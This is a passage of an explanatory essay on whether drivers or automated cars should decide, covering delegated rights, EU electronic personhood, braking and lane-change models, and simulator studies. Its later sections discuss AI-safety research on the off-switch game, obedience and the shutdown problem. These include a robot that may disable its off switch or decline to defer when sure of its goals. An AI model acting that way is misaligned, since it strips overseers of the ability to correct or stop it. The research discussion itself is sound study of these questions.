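A society could respond by keeping such machines out of use until they qualify. MirzaeiGhazi and Stenseke reject this as hasty, because machines may take a very long time to qualify and are useful in the meantime. They propose instead that the user, who does have freedom of action, transfer it to the machine so that it can act on the user's behalf. The user keeps the duty to respect other people's freedom and must compensate them, to some extent, if things go wrong.

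They compare this to hiring. A manager hires a data analyst and gives her access to sensitive files. While she works, the other board members may not interfere, because she is acting on the manager's right to run the project. If she leaks the files by mistake, the manager is responsible for having hired her and given her access. The analyst shares the responsibility, which a machine could not do.

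Forfeiture explains how someone who has a right can lose it by doing wrong, but it doesn't show that a machine incapable of doing wrong never had the right. To show that, MirzaeiGhazi and Stenseke rely on reciprocity, the idea that rules protect only those they also bind. An interest theorist could object that rules protect infants without binding them. MirzaeiGhazi and Stenseke would presumably reply that infants have other rights but not this one, which is plausible but limits the argument to freedom of action.

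How strong the conclusion is also remains in some doubt. The abstract of an earlier version, *Responsibility Before Freedom* (2023), stated that entities "cannot" have this freedom unless they meet the conditions, while the 2025 version has "should not". The difference matters to a legislature because a law giving a car such a right would attempt the impossible on the earlier wording, but would only be a bad law on the later one.

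It then matters who the user is. MirzaeiGhazi and Stenseke define the user as an agent who explicitly chooses to use a machine for some task. A robotaxi passenger has bought transport, so the user is the company that runs the cars, not the passenger. MirzaeiGhazi and Stenseke care who counts as the user because companies and states are among the biggest users of autonomous machines, and might use them to avoid responsibility if the rules allowed it.

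The definition is less clear for a privately owned car. The New Technologies Formation, an expert group that advised the European Commission on liability in 2019, pointed out that the owner of an autonomous car decides when to use it and enters the destination, while the producer's algorithms choose the route, the speed and everything else. So the owner may have lent the car her right to go to the dentist, but the producer decides how the car uses that right. Even the robotaxi passenger might count as a user if the app asked her to choose between a human driver and a driverless car. MirzaeiGhazi and Stenseke accept that their notion of a user needs more work and that cases with several users may cause problems.

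### Children, dogs and a machine nobody can predict

MirzaeiGhazi and Stenseke give small children as an example of people without full freedom of action. A three-year-old isn't allowed to go wherever he likes, and his parents can carry him away from a road without his consent. This supports MirzaeiGhazi and Stenseke's view, since he cannot yet recognise other people's rights or answer for ignoring them.

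Older children fit it less well. Parents usually let a child walk to school alone somewhat before they would hold her fully responsible for what she does on the way, partly because children learn responsibility by having some freedom. This doesn't do much to justify giving a car similar freedom, because parents take the risk largely for the sake of the child, who needs to grow up, and a car has no such need. Engineers who let a car practise on public roads before it is fully reliable have to justify the risk by what other people will gain.

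The philosopher Sebastian Köhler compares autonomous machines to trained dogs. If a dog bites someone, the person using it is responsible, or the trainer if the training was faulty. MirzaeiGhazi and Stenseke reply that trained dogs always work under somebody's supervision, so the comparison covers only supervised machines. The hardest cases involve machines that nobody is watching, such as an empty robotaxi on its way to a pick-up.

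The comparison works better for the lane change, where the driver is sitting in the car. Trainers teach guide dogs to disobey an order to cross the road when a car is coming. The handler has good reason to want this, and has arranged with the trainer for the dog's judgement to prevail in certain cases. This doesn't require the dog to have a right to decide when to cross. A car could have the same standing if somebody had made a similar arrangement with the driver.

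It is harder to hold a user responsible when she cannot predict the machine, because people don't usually blame someone for an event she could not foresee. Köhler argues that users and designers are responsible because they choose to rely on a machine knowing that they cannot predict it. MirzaeiGhazi and Stenseke object that awareness of a risk is not enough. A tourist knows that a robber might attack her on holiday, but if she takes reasonable care and is attacked anyway, she is not responsible for the attack. In their view, the user is responsible because accepting responsibility was a condition of letting the machine act, whatever she knew about the odds.

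They add that her responsibility is limited. In their example, an old man asks a passer-by to help him get a piece of furniture into his car, and she does. He turns out to be a thief. She meant no harm and was not careless, but they think she is responsible for making the theft possible, though not in the way she would be if she had stolen the furniture herself.

Many people would say that the passer-by is not to blame. She should probably help the police find the furniture, and she may feel bad about it, but punishing her would be unfair. This is awkward for MirzaeiGhazi and Stenseke, who set out to find someone accountable, which they define as open to blame or punishment. The example supports something closer to a duty to help put things right, which is less than they promised, though it may be all a society needs from the owner of an unpredictable car.

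MirzaeiGhazi and Stenseke also respond to the worry that manufacturers will become careless if users carry the responsibility. They argue that a manufacturer who designs a car negligently is responsible in the ordinary way, so there is no gap in responsibility for the user to fill. They expect users who must answer for their machines to prefer safer ones.

### How a machine might come to hold a right of its own

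MirzaeiGhazi and Stenseke accept that machines in the distant future might be capable of responsibility and so no longer need to use someone else's right, but they also think this may never happen. Machines are closer to meeting the other half of their condition, recognising rights. A chatbot can explain in detail who has right of way at a junction, and a robotaxi stops for pedestrians. Recognising a right presumably takes more than this, but it is no longer obvious how much more.

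A car is further from being open to blame. A court could order it off the road, but the owner would bear the loss. Engineers could retrain it after a crash, which might well make it safer, but they would be repairing it rather than punishing it. We normally blame people only if they can see that they did wrong and might have acted differently because it was wrong.

A machine that fully met the condition might make a poor car, because it would be no more obliged to follow its owner's plans than her neighbours are. The philosopher John Harris has worried about machines with ideas of their own, and a machine with an original right would be free to act on such ideas as long as it respected everyone else's freedom.

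A good safety record is easier to obtain, and it is a strong reason to let a machine decide. It is also part of how people earn permission to drive, since a learner gets her licence by showing an examiner that she can do it. But we also license her on the assumption that she can answer for what she does afterwards. MirzaeiGhazi and Stenseke note that an employee who makes far fewer mistakes than her colleagues is still responsible for her own wrongdoing. Similarly, a lift does not acquire rights by running for thirty years without hurting anyone.

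Finally, the law could simply grant the right. Companies can own property, make contracts and sue, though they have no feelings and act only through people. A legislature doesn't have to settle what a machine is before giving it a legal status, and European politicians have already considered creating one.

### Electronic persons

The European Parliament (2017), in a resolution on civil law rules for robots, asked the European Commission to consider six ways of dealing with the damage robots cause. Five involved compulsory insurance, compensation funds, limits on liability and a public register. The sixth was to create a legal status "in the long run" so that the most sophisticated autonomous robots could be "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. Parliament also stated that, for the time being, responsibility had to lie with a human. According to Maastricht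 University's *The timeline of e-personhood* (2019), Mady Delvaux, who led the work, said she wanted to start a discussion and was not presenting electronic personality as the best solution.

The sixth option attracted most of the attention. In an open letter, more than 150 experts in robotics, law, medicine and ethics called it "nonsensical and non-pragmatic" (Cuddy, 2018, *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU*). By June 2018 the letter had 257 signatories, one of whom explained its reasoning in RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018). The experts rejected the assumption that people could not be held liable for what self-learning robots do, and thought this assumption came from science fiction. They also argued that modelling the new status on a natural person might give robots human rights, contrary to the European Convention on Human Rights.

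The signatory had her own doubts about the resolution's definition of autonomy, which was the ability to take decisions and carry them out independently of outside control or influence. She wondered whether the Game of Life, a simple computer simulation in which cells live or die by fixed rules, takes decisions by that standard. She also asked how a robot could be free of outside influence if somebody had to build it.

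The human-rights objection seems weaker than the others. Parliament had proposed making robots liable for damages, and a legal status can be limited to that obligation. The New Technologies Formation observed that a legal person could in theory have obligations and no rights. But it thought such a person would be useless in practice, because it would need money to pay damages.

The experts gave the example of a fully autonomous car that was liable for its own accidents. Someone would have to pay the car's insurance premiums or give it assets, and it was not clear who. The new status would in effect cap what victims could recover, and if the money ran out, they would try to get around the cap by going after whoever benefited from the car. Creditors sometimes try to reach the people behind a company in the same way. The experts concluded that the new status was unnecessary, since people or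 companies could generally answer for the harm that even fully autonomous technology caused.

The European Parliament (2020) later adopted a similar view, stating in a second resolution that AI systems did not need legal personality because any harm they cause nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. The resolution also described automated decision-making as beginning when a user delegates a decision. This is close to MirzaeiGhazi and Stenseke's view that the machine acts on a right somebody else holds.

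Electronic personality would not have settled whether the driver or the car decides on a lane change. The law could make a car pay for its own accidents and still let the driver overrule it. A legislature could also forbid drivers to override automatic braking without making the car a legal person, much as it forbids them to ignore a red light.

In an address on 30 October to a meeting organised by the Pontifical Academy for Life, Pope Leo XIV (2026) said that machines are tools, not persons, and that giving them rights or legal personality risks obscuring human responsibility and leaving people who suffer harm to confront a faceless entity. He also quoted his encyclical *Magnifica humanitas*, in which he wrote that artificial intelligences have no experiences, body, joy or pain.

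These are separate arguments. An interest theorist could accept the second, about joy and pain, but it would fail if a machine turned out to have experiences. The first would still hold in that case, because a company could hide behind a machine that suffered as easily as behind one that didn't. The first argument is strong against original rights and against electronic persons with little money, but weaker against a delegated permission, as long as everyone knows who delegated it.

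Leo also said that people must keep real and well-informed control over any decision that concerns someone's life or freedom or involves force. His examples were lists of suspects, border databases and autonomous weapons, so he probably didn't have automatic emergency braking in mind. Such braking can save or end a life in less time than a driver needs to react, so requiring a person to approve each use would rule it out. For a car, the control might have to come earlier, when people test the function and decide what it may do.

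### The occupant's own right to decide

When a car gains authority, the person inside it often loses some. Her right to decide is much easier to establish than the car's. She can keep driving or hand the driving over, which is the kind of control a will theorist looks for, and she has an obvious interest in where she goes and how she gets there. In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), another expert group advising the European Commission made personal autonomy a guiding principle, and took it to include people's capacity to decide about their own movements.

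Fossa and colleagues, a team of philosophers and engineers, tried to turn that report into guidance for designers in *Operationalizing the Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2022). They recommend judging each function separately instead of the vehicle as a whole. This helps because a person's claim to decide varies greatly between functions. She has a very strong claim to choose the destination, or to take the coast road instead of the motorway, since neither choice affects other people much. Her claim to choose the speed is weaker, because other people would be in the vehicle's path. A lane change in heavy traffic affects strangers almost as much as it affects her.

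Automation can also add to a person's autonomy. A blind man who used to depend on his daughter for lifts could go out whenever he liked in a self-driving car. But someone who has driven for forty years and enjoys it would lose some autonomy if she could no longer drive herself.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow would accept that loss. He argues that once self-driving cars are much safer than people, human drivers will seem like drunk drivers, and the state should ban them. MirzaeiGhazi and Stenseke object that filming every citizen would reduce crime, but that this alone would not justify it, because people have a right to privacy. The comparison is imperfect, because someone who wants privacy at home usually endangers nobody, while even a careful driver puts other people at some risk. But MirzaeiGhazi and Stenseke are right that a gain in safety doesn't settle the matter by itself.

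The lane change is also a problem for their theory, because the car uses a borrowed right against the person who lent it. In their example, the loan protects the analyst from the other board members, but presumably not from the manager, who can take back the files whenever he wants. If a driver has lent the car her right to choose a lane and then turns the wheel, she seems to have ended the loan.

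A driver might have agreed in advance that she couldn't overrule the car. Ulysses told his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begged to be released. A driver who switches on a function that can block her, knowing what it does, has given a similar order. But many drivers never make that choice, because the function was already on when they hired the car.

Otherwise the car's permission has to come from somebody else. The obvious candidates are the people in the faster vehicle, because they have a claim against her that the law can authorise the car to protect. She never had a right to drive into them, so a car that stops her takes away no right of hers. That holds only if the car has assessed the situation correctly. If she is swerving round a ladder that has fallen off a van, and there is room to do it, the car has used other people's claim to stop her doing something she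 was entitled to do, and she may get hurt.

If the company is the user of a robotaxi, the car acts on the company's right, not the passenger's. She is therefore spared the blame when it hits someone, but if she wants to get out and the car drives on, she has lent it no right that she could take back. She would need a right against the company, for example to have the car stop at the next safe place when she asks.

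## Deciding when the machine's judgement should prevail

Choosing between the driver's judgement and the car's means comparing how often each is wrong and how much harm the mistakes do. Toshiyuki Inagaki, an engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, made this comparison with Thomas Sheridan, who had helped draw up the ten levels of automation. Their *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (2012) distinguishes two ways a driver's behaviour can fail to fit the traffic. In case alpha, she fails to do something the situation requires, such as braking when the vehicle ahead brakes hard, perhaps because she is distracted. In case beta, she does something the situation rules out, such as changing lane without noticing a faster vehicle behind. In each case the car could warn her or act by itself. If it acts, it takes authority from her on its own initiative, which Inagaki and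 Sheridan call machine-initiated trading of authority.

### Case alpha: the driver fails to brake

The car's computer first judges whether the traffic is unsafe (U) or safe (S). If it judges the traffic unsafe, it then judges whether the driver is taking action (A) or not (NA). Letters in quotation marks stand for the computer's judgements, and letters without them stand for the true state. P("U"|U) is therefore the probability that the computer judges unsafe traffic to be unsafe, and P("U"|S) is the probability that it judges safe traffic to be unsafe. The car intervenes only when the computer's judgements are "U" and "NA".

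Suppose the danger is real and the driver is doing nothing. A warning prevents the accident if the computer gets both judgements right and the driver then responds in time:

$$P_{\text{warning}} = P(\text{"U"}\mid U)\; P(\text{"NA"}\mid NA)\; P(\text{driver acts}\mid \text{warning})$$

Automatic braking doesn't depend on the driver's response:

$$P_{\text{braking}} = P(\text{"U"}\mid U)\; P(\text{"NA"}\mid NA)$$

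The extra factor in the first formula can't be more than one, so braking always prevents at least as many accidents as warning does.

The car may also step in when the traffic is safe and the driver is right not to brake. The probability of this is the same for both kinds of help:

$$P_{\text{wrong}} = P(\text{"U"}\mid S)\; P(\text{"NA"}\mid NA)$$

A needless warning is annoying and may teach the driver to distrust the system, while a car that brakes hard for no reason may get hit from behind. A third kind of mistake is failing to detect that the driver is already braking. Inagaki and Sheridan think this will be rare, since a car can easily detect its own brake pedal, and the result is only a somewhat harder stop than the driver expected.

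If the computer made no mistakes, automatic braking would clearly be better than warning the driver. Otherwise, the choice depends on how often the computer errs and how often drivers heed warnings. Suppose, using invented figures, that the computer detects 98% of real dangers and 99% of drivers' failures to act, that it wrongly detects danger in one safe moment in a thousand, and that drivers heed 70% of warnings. Warning then prevents 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.70, or 67.9%, of the accidents that would otherwise happen, and automatic braking prevents 0.98 × 0.99, or 97.0%.

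Braking prevents more accidents than warning, but danger is so rare that most of the car's interventions would be wrong. If 10 in a million moments when the driver is not braking are unsafe, braking prevents about 9.7 accidents and warning about 6.8, a difference of 2.9. In the other 999,990 moments, a braking system brakes wrongly about 990 times, and a warning system gives about as many wrong warnings. Each extra accident prevented therefore comes with about 340 wrong brakings. Braking is the better choice only if the extra harm of a wrong braking, compared with a wrong warning, is less than about 1/340 of the harm of an accident.

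If $n_U$ and $n_S$ are the numbers of unsafe and safe moments and $h$ is the share of warnings that drivers heed, the break-even point as a fraction of an accident is

$$\frac{n_U \; P(\text{"U"}\mid U)\;(1-h)}{n_S \; P(\text{"U"}\mid S)}$$

The computer's ability to detect that the driver isn't acting cancels out, because it raises the number of right and wrong interventions in the same proportion. The table shows the effect of changing one of the other figures.

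| Figures used | Extra accidents prevented by braking | Wrong brakings | Break-even harm of a wrong braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 2.9 | 990 | 1/340 of an accident |
| Drivers heed 95% of warnings | 0.5 | 990 | 1/2,040 |
| Drivers heed 30% of warnings | 6.8 | 990 | 1/146 |
| False alarms in 1 safe moment in 100,000 | 2.9 | 9.9 | 1/3.4 |

Detecting 100% of real dangers instead of 98% would move the break-even point only from 1/340 to about 1/333. Engineers who want to justify automatic braking should therefore work mainly on reducing false alarms.

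One way to reduce false alarms is to wait, so the computer can collect more information before judging. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that waiting makes warnings worse by leaving the driver less time to react. It harms automatic braking much less, because the driver doesn't need to react. The illustration is therefore a little unfair to braking, because it gives both systems the same false-alarm rate even though a braking system could wait longer before judging.

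### Case beta: the driver starts an unsafe lane change

In the lane change, the computer judges in the opposite order. It first looks for signs that the driver is about to move over, then checks whether the next lane is clear. One sign is how often she looks in the side mirror. Itoh reports in *Human Monitoring-Based Driving Support* that drivers of a simulated truck began checking it much more often about ten seconds before they started to change lanes.

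The car now has three options. It can warn the driver. It can apply soft protection, which makes the steering wheel stiffer but lets her overcome the resistance with more force. Or it can apply hard protection, which cancels her steering for a while and which she cannot override. If the lane change really is unsafe, the probabilities of preventing the accident are

$$P_{\text{warning}} = P(\text{"A"}\mid A)\; P(\text{"U"}\mid U)\; P(\text{driver breaks off}\mid \text{warning})$$

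$$P_{\text{soft}} = P(\text{"A"}\mid A)\; P(\text{"U"}\mid U)\; P(\text{driver breaks off}\mid \text{soft protection})$$

$$P_{\text{hard}} = P(\text{"A"}\mid A)\; P(\text{"U"}\mid U)$$

Hard protection comes out best, for the same reason that braking did. If the lane change is safe, all three options have the same probability of interfering wrongly, P("A"|A) P("U"|S). The driver can ignore a wrong warning or push harder against soft protection, but hard protection prevents her from changing lane.

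Inagaki and Sheridan describe the harm of blocking a driver as the loss of a chance to make a proper lane change. That loss is small if she only wanted to overtake a lorry, but large if she was steering round a ladder. Their model doesn't account for the ladder, because "safe" and "unsafe" describe only the lane she is moving into. If a faster vehicle were approaching from behind in that lane, the computer could correctly judge the lane unsafe and still be wrong to stop her from avoiding the ladder.

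False alarms are also harder to reduce in case beta. Engineers tend to prefer false alarms to missed dangers. Drivers differ in skill and in how much risk they accept, so no single threshold for a safe gap suits everybody. The computer also has to guess what the driver intends before she does it. If it wrongly stiffens the wheel when she was only looking in her mirror, she probably won't notice, because she isn't turning the wheel. A wrong warning would annoy her, so here acting has an advantage over warning, as long as the car does it silently.

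### What drivers accepted in the simulator

The Tsukuba group also tested these options on drivers. In *Adaptive Automation via Driver Behavior Monitoring*, Inagaki and Itoh (2006) give early results from ten students aged 21 to 24, who drove a moving simulator round an expressway at about 80 km/h. Every three seconds a voice gave them a sum to answer aloud, which partly distracted them from the traffic. In one scenario their lane closed ahead, and they had to move over while a faster vehicle was in their blind spot. In another the neighbouring lane closed, and a fast car cut in ahead of them and braked. Each student drove without help, with a spoken warning, and with a car that acted by itself, cancelling the driver's steering in the first scenario and braking in the second.

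| Scenario | Accidents without help | With a warning | With the car acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving over into a faster vehicle | 13 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Another car cuts in and brakes | 7 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The students found automatic braking as acceptable as the warning. In the lane change, they rated the steering block about as effective as the warning but significantly less acceptable. Inagaki and Itoh concluded that a warning was better for the lane change and that automatic braking was better when another car cut in.

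Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2007) found in *Support by Warning or by Action* that warnings and automatic action both prevented accidents, and that drivers' acceptance depended on the context. Drivers accepted a car that acted on its own initiative as long as it could not surprise them. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do, but are reluctant to let it stop them from doing what they want.

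The researchers set up the car in these experiments so that it never misjudged the traffic or the driver. Drivers resisted being blocked even though the car was always right, so better sensors alone may not overcome their resistance. The block may have felt like a malfunction to them because they couldn't see the vehicle it protected them from.

The accident counts support hard protection less than the equations do. Inagaki and Sheridan describe it as more effective than a warning, but in the early results there were three accidents with hard protection and one with the warning. With twenty attempts each, that difference could easily be due to chance. But hard protection with an error-free computer should have prevented every accident.

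Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2008), in *Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations*, then tested soft protection, which makes the steering wheel stiffer. Itoh reports 18 accidents in 40 attempts without help, 4 with warnings and 2 with soft protection, based on ten attempts at each of four traffic situations. All four accidents with warnings happened in one situation, where every unaided driver crashed and no driver with soft protection did. Itoh suggests that a driver who crashed despite the stiff wheel had misunderstood it. One vehicle was visible in the mirror and another was in the blind spot, and the driver apparently thought the resistance was about the visible one.

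Inagaki (2008), in *Smart Collaboration Between Humans and Machines Based on Mutual Understanding*, uses the drivers' reactions to distinguish two kinds of authority. He sees no serious concerns about a machine having authority to act when a person is unable to, but he considers it controversial for a machine to have authority to prevent a person from doing what she wants. The reactions of a handful of students in a simulator can't settle who is entitled to decide, and people sometimes dislike rules that are justified. But acceptance still matters, because a driver who hates a function will switch it off if she can.

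### Errors that go together, and drivers who adapt

The formulas multiply probabilities, which is correct only if the errors are independent. Inagaki and Sheridan assume this about the computer's two judgements, and in case alpha that seems reasonable, since one sensor monitors the road and another the brake pedal. The car's errors and the driver's are more likely to coincide, because low sun or heavy rain can hide a stopped vehicle from both. A detection rate measured over all dangers will then be too high for the dangers *missed by the driver*. In the illustration, if half of the ten unsafe moments occurred in fog and the computer recognised only 60% of those, automatic braking would prevent 7.8 accidents instead of 9.7.

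The formulas also treat the driver's response to a warning as fixed. In the illustration, drivers heed 70% of warnings, even though the car gives about 990 wrong ones for every 10 correct ones. Few people would go on heeding that many. If drivers heeded 30%, warnings would prevent only 2.9 accidents out of ten, and the case for automatic braking would be stronger.

Drivers can also come to rely on a system too much. Itoh compared two collision alarms. One used a standard stopping-distance formula and often sounded early, and the other sounded when that particular driver usually braked. When the vehicle ahead braked hardest, distracted drivers had 10 collisions in 200 attempts with no alarm, none with the early alarm and 3 with the personal one. But drivers with the early alarm also braked sooner than they otherwise would have, possibly because they had stopped judging the danger for themselves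 and were waiting for the sound. Itoh cites an earlier experiment in which some drivers began to wait for the alarm in this way and then braked significantly late when it failed. Itoh's drivers braked with the personal alarm much as they did with none.

Similar worries have affected regulation. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour*, reports that Japanese cars of the time used automatic emergency braking only to soften collisions, not to avoid them, because the authorities feared that drivers would stop watching the road. He doubts that they would. Emergency braking lasts a few seconds, so a driver gains nothing useful by leaving it to the car and has no time to correct the car if it brakes badly, and he thinks few people would take that risk with their own lives. This is plausible for a function that drivers almost never experience,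 but less convincing for one that activates every week, since the drivers who waited for the alarm were also risking a crash, though only in a simulator.

### Uncertainty about what the driver wants

Inagaki and Sheridan assume that the driver wants to avoid a collision, so the computer only has to understand the traffic. In the lane change, the computer may also be unsure what she is trying to do. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a paper on AI safety, offers a simple model of this problem.

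A robot tries to do what is best for a person but is uncertain what that is. It can take an action at once, switch itself off (which is worth zero), or propose the action and wait while she decides whether to allow it or press the off switch. She knows what the action is worth to her.

If the person always chooses what is best for her, waiting for her decision is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. She will allow the good actions and stop the bad ones, so being switched off is useful to a robot that has the same goals. This is an instance of the mathematical result that free information can't make a decision worse on average.

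A robot that is certain what a person wants has nothing to learn from her, so it should defer to her only if she never makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is certain of its task and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so it would be irresponsible to show him an off switch.

Most drivers fall somewhere between a toddler and a perfect judge. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, derived the value of waiting for a person who makes any pattern of mistakes. In slightly simplified notation it is

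$$V_{\text{wait}} = p^{+} r^{+} u^{+} + p^{-} (1 - r^{-})\, u^{-}$$

where $p^{+}$ is the probability that the action is good, $u^{+}$ is its average value when it is good, and $r^{+}$ is the probability that she decides correctly in that case. The symbols with a minus sign are the same quantities for a bad action, so $u^{-}$ is negative.

As an illustration, suppose the car is about to hold its lane against the driver's steering. If she has overlooked the faster vehicle, this is worth +10 to her. If she is avoiding something in the road, it is worth −10. The car puts the probability of the first at 0.6 and of the second at 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the car asks instead, and she answers wrongly with probability $e$ in either case, the value is

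$$0.6\,(1-e)\times 10 \;-\; 0.4\,e \times 10 \;=\; 6 - 10e$$

This is more than 2 whenever $e$ is below 0.4. A driver who is wrong more than a third of the time should therefore still make the final decision, because the car would be wrong 40% of the time.

The accuracy she needs for asking to be worthwhile rises quickly as the car's information improves. If the car were 95% sure that she had overlooked the vehicle, acting at once would be worth 9 and asking would be worth 9.5 − 10*e*, so asking would be better only if she were wrong less than 5% of the time. Her answer must also depend on the facts. In the earlier example, if she approved everything the car proposed, asking would be worth 2, the same as not asking. If she answered at random, it would be worth 1.

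### Machines that are sure of their goals

Later work places quite strict conditions on this result. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person sometimes errs, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that the robot needs a correct model of people as its source of information about the goal. Without those conditions, a machine may do better by its own standards if nobody can stop it.

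The motion planner with a fixed cost function has a settled goal, and nothing in its formula makes it defer to anyone, so engineers have to add deference as a separate rule. They also have to add a rule if a car must hand over driving whenever a person asks. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) separates this requirement from the off-switch game and calls it the shutdown problem. The machine should stop when somebody presses the button, neither prevent nor cause the pressing, and otherwise do its job well. Many researchers have found it hard to design a machine that is useful and also reliably stops when told to. Because engineers choose the rule for present cars in advance, the off-switch game is more useful as a calculation for them than as a description of what a car computes on the road.

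Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that in their game the person is the only source of information about what she wants. With another source, the robot might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide. This would be alarming in a very powerful AI system. In a car, the other source might be a better forward camera that can detect the ladder. The camera would make the car more likely to be right, and would weaken the case for asking the driver.

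### When the driver and the car know different things

In the original game, the person knows everything the robot knows. This is rarely true in a lane change, where the driver may have seen the ladder and the car may have detected the vehicle behind. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) found that in such cases the machine's best choice can be not to defer, even to a perfectly rational person who wants the same outcome.

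Their example is an assistant that helps a user delete files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether it has code for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and these are the payoffs from running the code:

| User's system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

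Suppose the assistant always asks. The user doesn't know whether the assistant has old or new code, so she should refuse on version 1.0, where running it averages −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it averages +2. The average over all four combinations is then 1. The assistant does better if it runs old code without asking, which loses 1 at worst, and asks only about new code, which might crash the computer. This raises the average to 1.75, and the user can infer from being asked that the code is new.

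A car could follow a similar policy. It might correct a slight drift by itself, where a mistake would do little harm, and let the driver decide when a mistake could be serious for her. Garber and colleagues also prove that if one party knows everything relevant that the other knows, that party can safely make every decision. The driver could take that role if the car told her everything it had detected, or the car could if she told it about the ladder, but neither exchange is realistic in a second. Giving the person more information, but not all of it, can even make it optimal for the machine to defer to her less.

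A further limitation of all these games in traffic is that their payoffs include only what the outcome is worth to the person the machine serves, not to the people in the faster vehicle. An engineer could add those people's injuries to the payoffs, but the driver would then no longer be the authority on what the action is worth.

### How obedient a car should be

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a machine that learns what a person wants from a series of orders. It also begins with the example of a self-driving car, which should let its owner take over when she thinks it is going too fast in snow, but shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

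Milli and colleagues model a person who gives a robot an order at each step, which the robot can follow or disregard. The person knows her own preferences but sometimes gives an order that doesn't serve them. An obedient robot always follows her orders. An autonomous robot instead estimates her preferences from all her orders so far and does whatever best satisfies that estimate. Milli and colleagues call its gain over the obedient robot the *autonomy advantage*.

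They prove that, with a correct model of the person, the best robot of the second kind never does worse on average than the obedient one, and does better unless her orders are perfect. After enough orders, it obeys her only when she is right. The worse her orders are, the more it eventually gains by disobeying, but the more slowly it learns from them.

The proof depends on the machine having the correct model of what the person wants. Suppose a car has learned to weigh journey time against comfort, and its owner asks for a slower, bumpier road because she wants to drive past her mother's house and see whether the lights are on. No weighting of time and comfort could make that road the best choice, so the car wrongly concludes that she has made a mistake and takes the usual road.

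Milli and colleagues tested this kind of error in simulations with ten possible actions and ten features that might matter to the person. A robot whose model lacked some of the features disobeyed too often, and could do worse than the obedient robot. A robot with extra, irrelevant features was more obedient than it needed to be, but still gained from its autonomy. So they recommend giving machines models with too many features rather than too few. They also suggest a trial period in which the robot obeys and records how often it would have followed a first order on its own judgement. If that is less often than it should be, its model is probably missing something, and it should go on obeying.

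They conclude that machines should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now they should "err on the side of obedience". This need not conflict with Inagaki and Sheridan, whose formulas favour the machine that acts, because a driver who fails to brake has usually given no order. She has missed something, and a car that brakes for her is not disobeying unless she has decided to steer round the obstacle. In the lane change, turning the wheel is an order, so a presumption of obedience applies. That presumption makes soft protection a better default than hard protection, and it fits what the drivers in the simulator were willing to accept.

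### When there is no time to ask

In the off-switch game, asking costs nothing. Garber and colleagues note that Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022 that the main results depend on this. On a motorway, asking takes time. If the delay costs $c$, asking in the lane-change illustration is worth $6 - 10e - c$, and it beats acting at once only if

$$10e + c < 4$$

Suppose the driver is wrong one time in ten and each second of delay loses 2 units. She then has to answer within 1.5 seconds, which is little time to understand a question she wasn't expecting. Hurrying her would also make her more likely to be wrong. Wängberg and colleagues list the inability to process information fast enough as one cause of bad decisions, and give millisecond stock trading as their example. So a faster vehicle can increase both $c$ and $e$.

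A driver's judgement cannot help, however good it is, if her answer comes too late. If the vehicle behind is 12 metres away and closing at 10 metres per second, it will arrive in 1.2 seconds, and a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to answer will answer after the collision. Asking her is then worth 0, the same as doing nothing, while acting at once is still worth 2.

Soft protection partly avoids this problem because the car can act without waiting for an answer. It stiffens the wheel at once, and a driver who has a reason to continue can override it by pushing harder. Emergency braking usually doesn't give her that chance. But even with soft protection, she can't judge well whether to push harder unless she knows what the car is resisting, as the driver who thought of the wrong vehicle found out.

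An agreement made in advance, like the one Ulysses made with his sailors, avoids the delay. The driver can spare a minute before the journey to decide how hard she must push to overrule the car.

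## Building the loop between driver and machine

Such an agreement helps only if the car keeps to it and the driver understands what the car is doing when the wheel stiffens. In 2012, engineers who worked on HAVEit, a European research project on highly automated cars and trucks, proposed a rule for checking such designs.

### Ability, authority, control and responsibility

The rule relates ability, authority, control and responsibility. Ability includes both skill and resources such as time, so a good driver with half a second to react lacks the ability to avoid a crash. The engineers distinguish authority to steer or brake from authority to change who steers or brakes. Responsibility covers both the duty to act and accountability afterwards.

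Nobody should have more authority than ability, or more responsibility than authority:

$$\text{responsibility} \le \text{authority} \le \text{ability}$$

Whoever is in control should have enough ability and authority for the task, and whoever had more control should carry more of the responsibility. The machine's share falls to the people and companies behind it.

The lane change shows how a design can break the rule. Suppose dirt covers the car's rear sensor. If the car may still resist the driver's steering to stay in its lane, it has authority without ability, and it should lose that authority and alert her to the change. Now suppose the sensor works and the motor is strong enough to steer the car back, but the manufacturer lets the car only flash a light. The rule allows this because a party may have more ability than authority. But it would be inconsistent to blame the car's side for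 not steering her back, unless the complaint is that the manufacturer gave the car too little authority.

Control can be missing even when both parties are able and permitted to act. If the driver thinks the car is checking her blind spot but the software leaves that check to her, nobody does it. The engineers call this a control deficit. When both parties steer at once, they call it a control surplus, which they consider less serious because the car can usually resolve it by giving the driver more control. That seems doubtful in the lane change, where giving the driver more control may cause her to hit the faster vehicle.

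Responsibility is misplaced if the car blocks her, she hits the ladder in her own lane, and her insurer treats the crash as her choice.

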